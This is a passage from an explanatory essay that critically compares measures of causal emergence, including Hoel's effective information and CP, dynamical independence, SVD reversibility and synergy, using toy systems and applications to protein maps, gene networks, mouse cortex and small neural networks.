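Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed another test in 2021. A macroscopic process is dynamically independent if, once we know its own past, the microscopic details don't help us predict its future. For a system in which only the present state matters, the condition is

I(next macrostate; present microstate | present macrostate) = 0.

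In the first system, the property of whether the two lights match passes this test, because knowing their exact state adds no information. The lamp that sometimes sticks on green after an orange flash fails it. The first theory groups red and orange as "not green", but if red and orange are equally likely, knowing which one is showing gives another 0.05 bits about whether the lamp will stick.

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes an earlier version of the idea, called causal independence, which involves searching for macroscopic variables that depend as little as possible on microscopic information. The paper distinguishes this from Seth's G-emergence, which combines a macroscopic variable's autonomy with its dependence on the microscopic variables. A macroscopic variable that doesn't depend on the microscopic variables scores well on causal independence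 and badly on G-emergence, so even measures from the same small group of researchers can disagree.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, point out that noise can meet the condition for dynamical independence without having any causal structure. In the first two-light system, for example, the first light by itself also passes, because its next state is a coin flip that nothing predicts. They therefore add tools from computational mechanics, a theory that describes a process by the memory needed to predict it.

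They distinguish three kinds of closure, which the review *Emergence* (2025) explains. A level is informationally closed if predicting it requires no details from lower levels. It is causally closed if we can control it without knowing those details, as a programmer controls a computer by changing the code without tracking individual electrons. Computational closure concerns a level's ε-machine, which is built by grouping all histories that lead to the same predictions. According to the review, informational and causal closure are equivalent, and both are stricter than computational closure.

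The ε-machine makes the noise easy to recognise. It has two states for matching, because we need to remember whether the lights matched, but only one for the first light, because no history helps us predict a coin flip. This improves on a bare test for independence and fits the ordinary idea that software has a logic of its own. But the full microscale is also closed, and a computer can have several closed levels of software, so closure doesn't show that a level is better than the others.

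### Reversibility without a search

The tests for independence and closure require someone to propose a macroscale or search for one. Measuring synergy doesn't, but it requires dividing the system into parts. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) avoid both requirements in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* by working directly with the transition matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix transmits that direction. If each state always leads to its own distinct successor, we can run the system backwards, and all the singular values are 1. Some become small when transitions are noisy or several states lead to the same one.

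In the simplest form of the measure, emergence is the average of the singular values at or above some threshold minus the average of all the singular values. For the first two-light system, the singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and without the zeros it is 1, so the emergence is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation with effective information, and Hoel says that the method approximates the gains of his first theory quite precisely. He has adapted it to his revised theory too. The two-light systems are exceptions, and they help to show what the method leaves out:

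| Test | Matching persists | Matching sets the first light | Both lights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best change in effective information | 0 | Loss of at least 0.33 bits | 0 |
| Synergy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is matching dynamically independent? | Yes | Yes, but only as noise | Yes, but only as noise |
| Gain in reversibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the first column, reversibility rises because it measures efficiency per state rather than total bits. The system's effectiveness also rises, from 0.5 to 1, which is the kind of gain the revised theory counts.

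The second column shows a different problem. Each singular value links a distinction among present states to a distinction among next states, and the two distinctions can differ. Here, whether the lights match at one step determines whether the first light is on at the next. A macroscale has to group states the same way at both steps, and no single grouping captures this rule. If we group the states by whether the lights match, the effective information drops to zero.

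The completely random system has the largest gain. Its only nonzero singular value corresponds to the fact that the system will be in some state, which is certain but uninteresting. A researcher could rule out such cases by requiring more than one macrostate, but that requirement doesn't follow from the singular values.

Liu and Zhang, one of whom helped develop the reversibility measure, acknowledge that the criteria can rank the same system differently. They also note that discarding small singular values doesn't always leave a valid transition matrix, since some entries may be negative. To get an actual macroscale, Zhang and colleagues also have to cluster similar rows into groups. The singular values are useful for deciding where to look in a large system, but they don't establish which macroscales it has.

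### Prediction or causation?

Hoel's main objection to several rival measures is that they measure prediction, not causation. Comolatti and Hoel describe a ring of elements that copy one another and are all in the same state. Nothing ever changes, so the past carries no information about the future, yet flipping one element would send a change all the way round the ring. Observed data can also suggest causation where there is none, as when a falling barometer predicts a storm it doesn't cause.

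Rosas and colleagues concede part of this, saying that "causality" means only predictive ability when they apply their theory to observational data. But Mediano and colleagues reply that the mathematics does not restrict the theory to such data. The formulas need only the joint probabilities of present and future states. If a researcher obtains these through interventions, then under some standard conditions the results concern causes in Pearl's sense. Mediano and colleagues add that predictive and interventionist analyses coincide when researchers measure every relevant variable.

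The first reply seems right. In both two-light systems, we can set the lights by hand and still find 1 bit of synergy. The second reply needs a qualification, because measuring every element of the copying ring won't help if none of them ever changes. The complaint also applies to *Emergence as the conversion of information*, which Hoel himself wrote with Thomas Varley, because it uses mutual information calculated from a system's long-run frequencies.

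*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* now carries out the interventionist version in detail. Setting all states equally often makes the parts independent of one another, so there is no redundant information among them. The unique contribution of each part is then its own effective information, and synergy is whatever remains:

synergy = EI of all the parts together − the sum of the EI of each part alone.

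An XOR gate switches on when its two inputs differ. It has 1 bit of effective information and neither input has any alone, so the whole bit is synergistic. For an AND gate, the two inputs together have 0.811 bits and each has 0.311 alone, which leaves 0.189 bits of synergy. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate redundancy but haven't agreed on one, a long-standing problem that this method avoids. But like effective information, the method depends on equal weights, and it needs the system's transition rule. If nobody knows the rule, researchers can train a model to predict the system and analyse that instead, but the results then describe the model.

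### Synergy in larger systems

The full decomposition becomes unmanageable as the number of parts grows, so Rosas and colleagues devised a quicker test. It takes the information a feature carries about its own future and subtracts the information each part carries about that future. A positive result guarantees emergence, but as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes, a negative result doesn't rule it out, and someone has to suggest a feature before the test can be run.

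In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) explain why the test often fails. Suppose a flock's centre of mass carries 2 bits of information about its own next position. Each of the flock's ten birds carries the first bit, and only the flock as a whole carries the second. The test subtracts the shared bit ten times, so it gives 2 − 10 = −8, even though there is 1 bit of synergy. Adding the shared bit back nine times gives the correct value of 1.

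Sas and colleagues apply successive corrections of this kind to a simulated flock of ten birds. When the birds didn't try to avoid one another and circled in a rigid formation, the old test gave −1.39 and the first correction raised this to 0.66. A looser, more lifelike flock went from 0.63 to 0.78. The same correction raised the score for real schools of fish from about zero to clearly positive. With all the corrections, however, the rigid flock scored higher than the lifelike one. Sas and colleagues didn't expect this and want more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion. The corrections also require a choice of redundancy measure, although the team says the options usually give similar results.

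It is unclear whether a good macroscale should have more or less synergy than its microscale. Varley and Hoel found that coarse-graining can turn redundant information into synergistic information, and they proposed this as a general account of emergence. The 2026 decomposition includes a network of six elements in which coarse-graining removes synergy instead. At the microscale, the elements affect one another jointly through combinations of logic gates. The grouping with the highest effective information merges them into three pairs, each of which determines the state of another. Its effective information is the maximum of 3 bits, and it has no synergy. The two studies weight the states differently and define synergy differently, so their results can both be correct. But if the best grouping of a system can have no synergy, we can't find the right level just by looking for the one with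 the most synergy.

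## Does the theory single out one level or many?

Hoel's first theory selects a single level for each system, the grouping with the most effective information. This is hard to reconcile with his own example of the computer, which has several useful descriptions. Neuroscientists likewise study single neurons, columns of neurons and whole brain regions, and none of these makes the others redundant. *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the version of the revised theory published in the journal Patterns in January 2026, gives the selection of a single level as one of two reasons for replacing the first theory. The other is the first theory's reliance on effective information, with the equal weights that Aaronson and others had criticised.

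Hoel attributes the search for a single scale of causal emergence to habit. In "I figured out how to engineer emergence," a post in his newsletter *The Intrinsic Perspective*, he recalls that he, Albantakis and Tononi had been trying to develop integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Under that theory's exclusion axiom, researchers look for a system's one dominant scale. The three did the same with causal emergence, although it didn't need the axiom.

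The first theory selects one level and excludes the others from the causal account. In the version of the eight-state chain where the seven noisy states behave differently from one another, it selects the macroscale, even though the macroscale leaves out those real differences, and excludes the microscale. Hoel now calls this kind of result counterintuitive. In the revised theory, a macroscale adds to the microscale's contribution rather than replacing it.

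Hoel wants a test that admits several scales and rejects most of the rest. He presents this as a middle way between two extremes. At one extreme, the biologist Denis Noble holds that biology has no privileged level of causation, but Hoel objects that some descriptions are plainly better than others. At the other, reductionists hold that only the microscale does anything, which would leave most of science studying things with no effects.

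### Gains along a path

The revised theory scores each scale by CP, which is the same quantity the first theory called effectiveness. The analyst then chooses a path from the microscale to some macroscale, merging states step by step so that each scale is coarser than the last. Each scale's causal contribution is the amount by which its CP exceeds that of the scale before it.

To choose a path, Hoel first finds the macroscale with the highest CP. If several tie, he takes the one that merges the fewest states. He then takes the longest path to it through dynamically consistent macroscales.

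His first example has eight states. Four of them lead one-to-one to each other. The other four all have the same transition probabilities and never leave their group. The path merges these four one at a time:

| Number of states | CP | Gain in CP | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | – | 2 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.32 |

The total gain, 0.33, is the system's degree of causal emergence. (Hoel prints the starting value as 0.66.) Further merging adds nothing, because CP can't exceed 1. For the same reason, a system's causal emergence can't exceed the gap between its microscale CP and 1, and an analyst can calculate this limit without looking at any macroscale.

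Hoel then measures how widely the gains are spread across the steps. If *p* is a step's share of the total gain, emergent complexity is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the steps. It is zero if a single step brings the whole gain, and log₂ of the number of steps if they all bring the same amount.

He compares two systems with eight states, both of which end as two macrostates of four. In the first, all four members of each group behave alike. The microscale contributes 0.14 and the last merger 0.18, out of a final CP of 0.41. Hoel calls this system top-heavy, and its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three, so the system has some structure between the microscale and the two large groups. Its emergent complexity is 2.56 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six steps. (Hoel gave 2.07 bits in the 2025 preprint.)

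The ranking is sensible, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The top-heavy system has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits, though one might expect a value near zero because Hoel describes it as having nothing between its microscale and its macroscale. The value is higher because the path merges identical states one at a time, and each merger raises CP a little. The original eight-state chain, which has one natural grouping, gets 1.99 bits by the same method. The chain in the table above gets 1.57 bits, almost the maximum for three steps, although its only natural macroscale is the last one.

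Hoel's shortcut based on singular values seems to come closer to counting levels than emergent complexity along a path does. It gives one contribution in the top-heavy system, of 0.61, and three in the other system, of 0.49, 0.06 and 0.06. Emergent complexity along a path measures how gradually CP rises, and a large group of identical states alone can produce a gradual rise.

### Comparing all the groupings

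A single path also misses any grouping that doesn't lie on it. In *Engineering Emergence* (October 2025), Abel Jansma and Hoel remove this restriction. For a system with eight states, they calculate the CP of all 4,140 possible groupings. They define a grouping's contribution as its CP minus the highest CP of any finer grouping that can be turned into it by merging states. They keep only the groupings with a positive contribution and call these the emergent hierarchy.

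The smallest worked example has five states: a source that leads into a cycle of two states, and two sinks where the system ends up. The states can be grouped in 52 ways, but only five of these groupings contribute, including the microscale. The largest gain comes from the grouping an engineer would probably choose, with one macrostate for the source, one for the cycle and one for the sinks.

The rule sometimes leaves a longer list. In Hoel's first example, there are 14 ways to merge the four identical states, partly or fully. All 14 count as contributing macroscales, because each has a higher CP than every finer grouping below it, but 13 of them are partial merges that nobody would use. Their gains also overlap, so the 14 contributions add up to 1.47, more than four times the largest possible rise in CP in this system (0.33). The newsletter's comparison of the method to cutting up a pie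 fairly therefore doesn't fit this example. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that contributions generally don't add up to the highest possible CP, and hope that later work will find a rule that preserves the total.

They also studied larger systems by growing networks of 40 nodes. Each node stands for a state and each link for a possible transition, and all the links out of a node are equally probable. They linked each new node to one existing node, and a parameter α set how strongly the choice favored nodes that already had many links. At α = 1 this produces a scale-free network, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few.

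Below α = 1, the contributions clustered near the microscale, and between 1 and 1.5 they moved towards the coarse scales. Jansma and Hoel measured complexity by combining how evenly the gains were spread over different degrees of coarseness with how much they varied among groupings of the same coarseness. This measure peaked at around α = 1. They suggest that such systems are literally scale-free, since no one scale dominates.

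These results come from five networks at each setting and an incomplete search. Forty states can be grouped in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the program repeatedly merges whichever pair of states gives the highest CP, and follows a few branches. It can miss scales that contribute, and it can overestimate a coarse scale's contribution, because that contribution depends on the best finer scale the program has found.

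Jansma and Hoel also give an example with only one contributing macroscale. The system has eight states in two separate cycles of four. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.2 or moves to the next state in its cycle with probability 0.8. The microscale's CP is 0.76. Treating each cycle as a single macrostate raises CP to 1, and no other grouping has a higher CP than the finer groupings below it. So the revised theory can identify a single emergent level, but only for some systems.

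### Dividing by a smaller number

Since CP is determinism plus specificity minus 1, we can write out both terms for a scale with *n* states:

CP = (1 − H(next | present)/log₂ *n*) + H(next)/log₂ *n* − 1

CP = I(present; next)/log₂ *n*

CP is therefore mutual information divided by the size of the scale in bits, whatever intervention distribution the analyst uses. (Merging all the states into one makes both numbers zero, so Hoel sets that scale's score to zero by convention.) A macroscale can have a higher CP because it carries more information or because it has fewer states.

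The Intrinsic Perspective says that the revised theory "side-stepped" the debate about intervention distributions, because causal emergence appears under many choices of weights. Aaronson had objected that the macroscale's extra bits come from using different trials at the two scales. So we can test Hoel's claim on the eight-state chain by using the same trials at both:

| Scale and trials | Mutual information (bits) | log₂ *n* | CP |
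|---|---|---|---|
| Microscale, equal weights | 0.544 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Macroscale, same trials | 0.544 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Macroscale, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel is right that CP still rises with the same trials, from 0.18 to 0.54. But the mutual information doesn't change, so the whole gain comes from dividing by 1 instead of 3. The divisor is smaller because there are two states instead of eight, a difference Aaronson never denied.

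Hoel's own demonstration works the same way. He takes the system with two groups of four in which each state leads at random to a member of its own group, and uses the observed frequencies at both scales, so that the weights match. He then gradually makes each state more likely to stay where it is, until none of them ever changes:

| Stage | Information, micro and macro (bits) | CP, micro and macro |
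|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | 0.33 and 1 |
| Midpoint | 1.45 and 1 | 0.48 and 1 |
| End | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

At the midpoint, grouping the states loses 0.45 bits but doubles CP. By the end, the macroscale has lost two-thirds of the information, yet its CP still equals the microscale's. With matched trials, CP rises whenever a grouping keeps a larger share of the information than of log₂ *n*. Grouping eight states into two therefore raises CP if it keeps more than a third of the information. The data-processing inequality rules out a gain in information, but not a gain in the ratio of information to log₂ *n*.

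The smaller divisor also helps to explain why systems come out as top-heavy. Merging two of eight states reduces log₂ *n* only from 3 to 2.81, whereas the last merger, from three states to two, reduces it from 1.58 to 1. Even if a system's mutual information stayed the same at every level, the last merger would produce 55% of the gain in CP. In Hoel's top-heavy example, it produces about two-thirds. The effective information in that system is about 0.41 bits at both the microscale and the macroscale, so top-heaviness comes mostly from the logarithm. The logarithm can't explain the bottom-heavy networks that Jansma and Hoel found, which makes them the more interesting result.

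Hoel prefers a ratio. He argues that the size term prevents the first theory from tracking how causation changes across scales, so that it misses the macroscale in the system with two groups of four. If the question is how reliably and specifically the states at a given scale lead to one another, CP is a suitable measure, and a perfect light switch should get the maximum score even though it has only two positions.

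In 2017, however, Hoel defended the size term by comparing a switch with a dial that has 256 settings, both of which have a CP of 1. A student who gets all ten questions right in a short test has a higher percentage than one who gets 80 out of 100 in a long test, but it would be odd to conclude that the first student knows something the second doesn't. The percentage and the total are both useful, and I think they measure different things.

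The change affects whether a grouping counts as a gain or a loss. *Engineering Emergence* includes a system with six states whose CP is 0.63. Grouping the states into three particular pairs raises this to 0.84, and the paper presents the grouping as especially informative. Multiplying each CP by the base-2 logarithm of the number of states gives the effective information, which falls from 1.63 bits for the six states to 1.33 bits for the three pairs, so the first theory would have counted this grouping as a loss.

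### What does the macroscale add?

Hoel maintains that the gains are real additions. In the comments on his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, a reader asked how a gain could be irreducible if the macroscale can be worked out from the microscale. Hoel answered that the macroscale adds the error correction itself. He calls this "non-mysterious irreducibility" and compares it to an XOR gate, where neither input is informative alone, yet there's no mystery about how the two together determine the output.

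The comparison seems to me to fail on the important point, because one input of an XOR gate leaves out what the other input contains, while the microscale of the eight-state chain leaves out nothing. *Quantifying emergent complexity* says that gains in CP are irreducible by definition. That is true, since a gain is whatever exceeds the score of the finer scale, but the definition doesn't establish that a higher ratio is additional causation.

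Hoel also calculates CP from sufficiency and necessity. In the eight-state chain, grouping states raises sufficiency from 0.25 to 1 and necessity from 0.89 to 1. Grouping also makes each event more probable, but in pure noise this alone does not raise the sum of the two measures. For example, if each of eight states leads to every state with equal probability, grouping them into two sets of four raises sufficiency from 0.125 to 0.5 and lowers necessity from 0.875 to 0.5, so their sum minus 1 stays at zero.

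It is partly right where a system has some structure. In the system with two groups of four, as in the earlier one with 16 states, half of the gain comes from describing the effect more coarsely and half from describing the cause more coarsely. The second half is a better reason to prefer the macroscale.

### Which scales count?

*Engineering Emergence* says that the weights don't affect whether causal emergence exists at all, which is correct for a great many systems. But the weights can affect which scales contribute, and anyone who wants to know the level at which a system works needs to know which ones do.

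We can see this by adding a steady blue to the indicator lamp. Red and orange still flicker at random, while green and blue each stay as they are. Here are the CP values for the lamp's four colours and two coarser descriptions:

| Trials | Four colours | Flickering, green or blue | Flickering or steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights at each scale | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weights on the colours at every scale | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
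| Flickering in 10% of trials at every scale | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Merging red with orange raises CP in every row, but the effect of merging green with blue depends on the weights, even though the lamp is the same. With Hoel's recommended weights, "flickering or steady" only ties with the finer description below it, so it contributes nothing. In the second row it gains only 0.05 and would join the emergent hierarchy. In the third row it does much worse than the microscale. An analyst can insist on Hoel's weights, but then the list of levels depends on the assumption the revised theory was supposed not to need.

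Hoel's 2025 preprint at least guarded against misleading groupings with a strict test of dynamical consistency. The test placed a random walker on each state and compared its progress at the two scales over the next five steps. Any discrepancy disqualified the macroscale. Jansma and Hoel dropped this test. They report that the test made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

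The consistency test can decide whether a system has any contributing macroscale. Take the lamp from earlier that is usually red, flashes orange and sometimes sticks on green after an orange flash. Its three colours have a CP of 0.52, and merging red with orange into "not green" raises this to 0.86. Without the test, the merged description counts as a contributing macroscale, but the test rules it out and leaves the lamp with none. The merged description badly overstates the risk of sticking over many steps, and it allows the ambiguous interventions to which Eberhardt and Lee objected. The later version of the revised theory is therefore open to their criticism again.

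Liu and Zhang, by contrast, count a rise in effective information as emergence only if the coarse-graining turns the microscale's dynamics into the macroscale's. They also require that a macrostate can stand in for the microstates it summarises, and that the errors in both directions are small. Their test is more realistic than Hoel's original one, but allowing larger errors lets more levels qualify.

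### What "privileged" can still mean

The revised theory can still be used to pick a single scale if someone needs one. Hoel suggests taking, of the macroscales with the highest CP, the one that merges the fewest states, or bringing back the size term and weighing it against CP. In his first example, both methods lead to the scale with five states. In the system with two cycles, they lead to different scales, because CP is higher at the scale with two macrostates (1 against 0.76) while effective information is higher at the microscale (2.28 bits against 1). CP suits someone who wants the most reliable summary, and effective information suits someone who wants the most control.

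"Privileged" might instead mean belonging to the small set of scales that improve on every scale beneath them. This weaker claim is enough to answer Noble, because it distinguishes machine code from a random jumble of logic gates. A computer's circuitry, machine code and operating system could all belong to the set, but this wouldn't single out any of them as the level at which the computer really operates. Two scales in the set also need not be coarser and finer versions of the same description.

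The safest members of this set are groupings that discard no information, such as "flickering, green or blue". They raise CP for any trials that the two scales share, provided there is some information to begin with. Here the advantage does come from the system, because the differences between the merged states have no effect at the macroscale. But the advantage is only that the microscale contains redundancy, which is consistent with reductionism.

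A reversible and deterministic microscale would leave no room for causal emergence, because its CP is already 1. Hoel replies that only a closed model of the entire universe could be like that, and that such a model contains no causation because nobody can intervene on it from outside. He may be right, but causation would then be absent at every scale of the model, leaving no basis for comparing macroscales with the complete physical description.

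Other ways of finding levels also produce more than one. Rosas (2026), in *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction*, derives levels from symmetries, which are changes to a system's states that leave its rules the same. He shows that a symmetry in the dynamics produces multiple macroscopic levels, arranged according to the symmetry's structure. An observer who sees only part of the system forms a matching hierarchy of beliefs, which can be updated separately at each level. The paper illustrates this with Hopfield networks, a simple model of memory, and with models of gene regulation.

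The system with two cycles of four is useful for comparing the approaches. Moving every state one place along its cycle leaves the rules unchanged, and this symmetry leads to a description that records only which cycle the system is in. Moving every state two places also leaves the rules unchanged, and leads to a finer description that merges opposite states in each cycle, so it also records whether the system is at an odd or an even position. Both descriptions are exactly consistent with the microscale. The finer one has 1.28 bits of effective information and the coarser one has 1 bit, but Jansma and Hoel's rule keeps only the coarser one because the finer one's CP of 0.64 is lower than the microscale's 0.76. A researcher who needs to know whether the position is odd or even must therefore use a level that, according to the revised theory, contributes nothing.

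## What has been measured in biological and artificial networks?

The lamps, chains and logic gates discussed so far are invented examples, so their transition matrices are fully specified. Nobody has a complete matrix for a cell or a brain, so to score a real system, researchers have to derive the matrix from something else, such as a map of connections or a model fitted to recordings. The score then reflects causation only to the extent that this source does.

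### Turning links into transitions

*Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks* (Klein and Hoel, 2019) applies the first theory to networks by imagining a walker who moves at random along the links. Each node is a state. If a node has four links, the walker takes each with probability 1/4. If the links differ in strength, Klein and Hoel rescale each node's outgoing strengths to add up to 1. They then compute effective information (EI) from the resulting transition matrix in the usual way.

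In a star-shaped network with one hub and seven spokes, the walker goes from the hub to a random spoke and from any spoke back to the hub. Merging the spokes into a single macro-node raises the EI from 0.544 bits to 1 bit. Both values match those for the eight-state chain, and for the same reason. Merging raises the hub's share of the trials from an eighth to a half. Aaronson's objection therefore applies to networks too.

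Klein and Hoel's program merges a node with its neighbours for as long as EI keeps rising, rather than checking every grouping. It rejects the resulting macro-node if, after 500 steps, walkers on the merged network are distributed differently from walkers on the original. Klein and Hoel scored 84 real networks of up to 40,000 nodes, including social networks, power grids and metabolic networks. Biological networks had lower effectiveness on average than technological ones. In samples of 50 to 200 connected nodes, the biological networks also showed more causal emergence.

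Klein and Hoel warn that EI has a causal meaning only if the links stand for real dependencies. Even then, a map of links leaves out what each part does with its inputs. In the network of six AND gates, each gate sends its output to both gates in the next pair, so a walker has two equally likely moves from every gate. The EI of this map is 1.585 bits, and merging each pair into one node does not change it. But the same merging raises the EI of the gates themselves from 2.43 bits to 3 bits, because their states are combinations of "on" and "off" across the whole network, not single gates. Replacing every AND gate with an XOR gate would also raise the microscale's EI from 2.43 bits to 3 bits without changing the map.

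### Protein networks in 1,840 species

In *Evolution and emergence*, Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to maps of which proteins interact inside cells, for example by binding to each other. The maps cover 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea and 190 eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), with almost 8.8 million interactions in total.

Effectiveness averaged 0.77 for bacteria and 0.72 for eukaryotes. When Klein and colleagues merged proteins into macro-nodes, the eukaryotes gained more EI than the bacteria, even after adjusting for network size. Many eukaryotes, such as yeast, are single-celled, so these results don't compare multicellular with single-celled life. Klein and colleagues only speculate that the transition to multicellular life involved something similar.

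The researchers explain the result by a trade-off. If a protein can interact with many partners, its effects are uncertain, but the cell is less likely to fail when one partner is missing. A cell could get resilience from this uncertainty among single proteins and still work reliably at the level of groups. To test the idea, the researchers deleted proteins from the maps and measured how much each network broke up. Proteins inside macro-nodes had an average resilience score of 0.543, compared with 0.331 for the rest. However, the program tends to merge proteins with similar connections, and losing one of several similarly connected proteins does little damage to any network, whether or not evolution favoured that arrangement.

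The best evidence that the gains aren't an accident comes from shuffled maps. When Klein and colleagues rewired the links at random but kept each protein's number of partners, at most 3% of the original causal emergence remained. So the gains depend on which proteins are connected, and random errors in the data would probably have reduced them. But shuffling can't rule out systematic errors. If biologists have studied some groups of proteins more closely than others, the maps will contain clusters that reflect the biologists' interests.

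The difference in effectiveness between bacteria and eukaryotes is easier to attribute to incomplete data. In a network of 1,000 proteins with ten partners each and no hubs, effectiveness is 0.67. If researchers had found only half of the partners, it would be 0.77. That increase is twice the difference between bacteria and eukaryotes, so a moderate difference in how completely biologists have mapped the two groups could account for the difference in effectiveness.

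The walker's equal probabilities are also an assumption, because how often two proteins bind depends on how much of each the cell contains. Klein and colleagues tried uneven probabilities on the maps of 50 bacteria and 50 eukaryotes, and the change affected both groups about equally. But they didn't intervene on any cells, and a walker's step from one protein to another doesn't correspond to any particular event in a cell. The study is therefore better evidence about redundancy in the maps than about the scale at which cells work.

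### Gene networks that learn

A gene regulatory network describes how genes switch one another on and off. Researchers can simulate such a network, apply a stimulus and see what happens, which is closer to a real intervention than a random walk on a map. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) trained simulated networks with the method best known from Pavlov's dogs, in which a neutral stimulus comes to produce a response after repeated pairing with one that already does. Their main result was that this training increased the networks' integrative causal emergence.

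A follow-up, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, reports that further stimuli can erase such memories without removing any connections, and that the gains in causal emergence remain. If experience can change a network's behaviour without changing its connections, a score based only on the connections will miss the change. The mechanism here comes from the model's rules, so the results apply to real cells only as far as those rules do.

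### Training a neural network to find the macroscale

For many systems, researchers have only a record of what the system did, without a map or a set of rules. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, train neural networks to find macroscales in such records, using a method they call Neural Information Squeezer Plus (NIS+).

One part of NIS+ compresses the recorded signals into fewer macro-variables. A second part predicts these variables one step ahead, and a third turns the prediction back into a full set of signals. Training maximizes the EI of the second part while keeping the reconstructed signals close to the real ones. Without this constraint, NIS+ could reach a high EI with a macroscale that had little to do with the data. Yang and colleagues added the constraint partly to answer Eberhardt and Lee. Liu and Zhang describe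 it as a correction to the original theory.

Calculating EI requires setting the macro-variables to all their values equally often, which is impossible with recorded data. NIS+ approximates this by giving rare values more weight. For example, if a variable was high for 10% of the recording and low for the rest, each high moment counts nine times as much as each low one.

Reweighting corrects for uneven frequencies, but it doesn't make a correlation causal. In the earlier barometer example, storms followed 80% of low readings and 5% of the others. If we use these percentages as a transition matrix and weight the two kinds of reading equally, we get 0.48 bits of effective information from the barometer to the weather, when the true figure is zero. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the data include every relevant variable, which is reasonable for a simulation but rarely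 for a brain.

The method works well in simulations, where the right answer is known. Yang and colleagues simulated an epidemic that two numbers describe completely, the shares of healthy and infected people. They duplicated each number and added noise to get four signals. NIS+ recovered the two-variable dynamics and predicted ten steps ahead better than the other neural networks they tried. It also did better when they left part of the range out of the training data. This shows that NIS+ can find a macroscale hidden in simulated data, but not that the macroscale it finds in a brain is the right one.

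### Recordings from brains

Yang and colleagues also applied NIS+ to brain scans of 830 people watching the same film, and the method summarised their brain activity in a single macro-variable. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, obtained a similar result from five mice. They recorded neurons across the top of the cortex while each mouse was awake, under anaesthesia and recovering. They combined the neurons into 32 clusters and used NIS+ to describe the activity with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 variables.

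EI was highest for the single variable. Its gain over the 32 clusters was largest when the mice were awake and smallest under anaesthesia, whichever of the two anaesthetics was used. Wang and colleagues also calculated emergent complexity, a measure from Hoel's revised theory, but used gains in EI instead of CP. In the mouse they describe in most detail, the gains were spread more evenly across scales when it was awake than when it was anaesthetised.

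Wang and colleagues call the single variable the "conscious variable". The name seems premature, because the variable also had the highest EI when the mice were unconscious. The anaesthetic was a real intervention on the whole animal, but the interventions on the variables themselves took place only inside the fitted model.

The single variable's lead may also be partly due to how NIS+ calculates scores. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* points out that the original theory covered only discrete states, whereas brain signals vary continuously. For continuous signals, the equivalent of setting all states equally often is to choose values evenly from a range whose width the analyst must decide. If a signal determines its own next value apart from a fixed amount of noise, doubling the range adds about 1 bit of effective information, because twice as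 many settings have distinguishable effects. This adds about 32 bits for 32 independent signals but only about 1 bit for a single macro-variable. An analyst could therefore make the microscale score higher than the macroscale by choosing a wide enough range.

Yang and colleagues deal with this by dividing EI by the number of variables, so that a wider range adds the same amount at every scale. But this favours descriptions with few variables. Suppose one of 32 signals carries 3.2 bits about its own future and the other 31 are noise. The average is 0.1 bits across all 32 signals, but keeping only the useful one raises it to 3.2 bits, even though the total is the same. The gains in CP from dividing by the logarithm of a smaller number of states are much like this.

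The difference between waking and anaesthesia is more convincing than the single variable's higher score, because it compares the same two scales in both conditions. But it comes from five mice, with recordings of 100 seconds awake and 600 seconds under anaesthesia.

### Injecting noise into artificial networks

Researchers know every connection in an artificial neural network and can set any unit to any value, so they don't need to infer the mechanism. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) used this to measure effective information one layer at a time. They set all the units in a layer to independent random values, recorded how the next layer responded, and repeated this ten million times. They then sorted the values into bins and calculated the mutual information between the two layers.

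For a single connection to a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at both ends, effective information (EI) peaks at a weight of about 2.7. EI is lower at much larger weights because most inputs push the output close to its maximum, so changing the input makes little difference.

Marrow and colleagues measured EI in very small networks, one that sorted iris flowers into three species and another that recognised handwritten digits. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and left out the digits 5 to 9. In three training runs for each task, EI changed most while the networks were learning fastest. It was mostly flat once they had begun to overfit, meaning that they still improved on the training data but not on new data. Marrow and colleagues didn't compare a layer with coarser versions of itself, so they didn't measure causal emergence.

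Their scores depend on the number of bins. If a connection passes its input on unchanged, EI is 3 bits with eight bins and 6 bits with 64, and it keeps growing as the bins get finer. Marrow and colleagues reply that EI rises and falls with the weight in the same way whatever the number of bins, so comparisons are safe if everyone uses the same number. They also report that the values converge with enough bins, and the preprint's supplement shows this for the separate effects of single units in a layer of 30. Those values can converge because the other 29 inputs act as noise and limit how much one unit can convey, but the values for a connection without noise can't.

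The choice of range can create causal emergence by itself. Suppose a unit passes on any input between 0 and 1 but gives an output of 1 for anything higher. We divide both the inputs and the outputs into steps of one-eighth, then merge all the inputs that produce the highest output step:

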